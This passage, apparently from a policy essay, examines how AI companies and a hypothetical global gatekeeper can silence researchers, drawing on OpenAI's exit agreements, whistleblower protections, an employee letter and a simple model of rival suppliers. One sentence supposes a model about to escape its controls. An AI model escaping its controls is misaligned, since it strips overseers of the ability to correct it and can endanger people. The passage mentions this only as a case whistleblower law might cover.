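
when the true share is 5 ÷ 20 = 25 per cent. Every paper is accurate, and no academic has censored herself. This is a different harm from servility, and courage would not cure it, because the academics never get the data that would have embarrassed their host.

In the example, the gatekeeper could do the same with its safety report by giving the researcher every model she asked for except the one on which the faulty test had failed.

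### What OpenAI's departing staff signed

OpenAI's exit agreements seem at first to be a good test of whether power can silence people without being used. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned as pay, often worth millions of dollars.

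Vox, which published her reporting, later obtained the documents. One letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, and some agreements expired after seven days. When a former employee hired a lawyer and resisted, the company instead told him he would be unable to take part in future equity sales. Its incorporation papers also let it cancel the equity of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

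Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, although his signature was on the incorporation papers. Even if OpenAI never took any equity, this is a poor example of deference without interference, because the threat was itself interference. The company told people in writing what they might lose, and most of them signed.

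#### What they withheld

Former staff certainly kept the existence of the agreements secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed them, including some who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. Until Piper's report, anyone who trusted their judgement of OpenAI had no way of knowing about the promise not to disparage it.

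It is much harder to establish what else they would have said. The Decoder quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who said he signed only to avoid losing his equity, but this does not show what, if anything, he left unsaid. Another former employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, commented under the LessWrong post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

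The same person nevertheless believed that many researchers, including themselves, felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside small trusted groups. The commenter blamed ordinary confidentiality agreements, the wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and the companies' informal power. A company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. This is one person's account, but it fits the republican theory better than the equity threat does. A company needs no contract clause to use such informal power, and a critic could rarely prove that the company had used it.

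#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from their promise unless it was mutual. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company told them they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed.

Little criticism came out at first after the release, though much should have if the agreements had been holding back a lot of it. Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when the LessWrong post appeared. Piper replied in a comment, preserved in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that the company had released people widely and that most of them had said nothing. One early employee explained that their release did not cover the promise to keep the agreement secret, and stayed quiet until OpenAI gave permission to mention it. Others may have had no serious criticism,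 or may have feared the informal power that the release left in place.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's priorities and its treatment of dissent. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the exit agreement, so the release from that agreement cannot explain his frankness. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a three-page sworn-style declaration, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

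#### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much risky AI work is legal. A California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It forbids AI developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports they make to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company.

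This would help a safety engineer who discovered that a model was about to escape its controls. It would probably do little for one who only thought a test was weak, or who wanted to tell a newspaper. The researcher in the example would get nothing from it because she does not work for the gatekeeper.

### The employees' letter of 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". This is some evidence against the claim that people who depend on an AI company will keep quiet about AI.

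Part of the explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. An employee who signs something her employer supports takes little risk and may even please her manager. People who signed before they knew their employer's view took more risk, though a company would struggle to punish hundreds of valued engineers at once. The letter is good evidence that employees of AI companies can speak publicly about the direction of their industry, but much weaker evidence that one of them could safely publish a flaw in her own employer's safety report.

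The endorsement also makes it hard to tell who agreed with the letter. An employee who thought it mistaken might have signed to fit in, as Penney's conformity theory would predict, or kept the objection private. To find out, someone would have to compare the share of staff who signed at companies that endorsed the letter with the share at companies that opposed it.

### Who would be left to protect a critic

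Outspoken researchers have usually had somewhere else to work. Markov had a job at a rival company when he attacked Altman. China scholars advise their students to use archives in Taiwan, Japan or the United States as well, so that losing access to one archive does not end a project. One of Kempner's respondents moved to a country more supportive of science. In 2025, 4 per cent of Ithaka S+R's respondents looked for work abroad because of restrictions on their research.

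The earlier calculation, in which a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 kept the researcher from publishing a paper worth 1 to her, can show how much these alternatives matter. Suppose that three other suppliers offer equally good models and each has an even chance of accepting her after a cancellation. She loses everything only if all three refuse, so the chance is

0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025

Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.25, so she publishes. Without rivals, a court would have to block seven out of eight hostile cancellations to protect her equally well. But the number of rivals matters less than whether they decide independently. If all three suppliers always made the same decision, perhaps because they shared a low opinion of troublemakers, her chance of losing everything would be 1 per cent. Her expected loss would then be exactly 1, and she would have no clear reason to publish.

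Alternative funders also have to be able to support the work. A quarter of Kempner's respondents said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH, yet all but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again because, they said, only federal grants could pay for projects as large as theirs. Even in a country with many foundations, the NIH had little competition as a funder of the most expensive work, and researchers changed their proposals to suit it. Researchers experimenting on the most advanced AI models are likely to be in the same position.

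Rivalry protects some critics much better than others. Anthropic has a reason to hire a talented critic of OpenAI, but neither company has much reason to hire someone who argues that both should close. A rival government may welcome a dissident mainly for her value as propaganda. A gatekeeper could help such people. It could order every AI company to admit independent testers, whereas Longpre and colleagues could only ask companies to volunteer, and it could require Meta to hand over the data that Wagner's academics never received. If it did both, researchers might criticise AI companies more freely than anyone can today.

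She would have no such freedom to criticise the gatekeeper itself. She would need its licence in every country, no rival company could offer her a model without its consent, and a private foundation could pay her salary but not replace her access. Tenure might protect her job, as it does for some academics now, and she could still study public documents and models that people had already downloaded, but none of this would let her repeat the experiment that exposed the flaw.

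A single global gatekeeper would remove most of what has protected outspoken researchers so far, at least for work on the most advanced models. Legal rights could replace some of that protection, but they would have to be much stronger than the ones AI researchers have now. California's whistleblower law protects only certain employees, and only from their employer. OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements largely because of a journalist's reporting and a public outcry.
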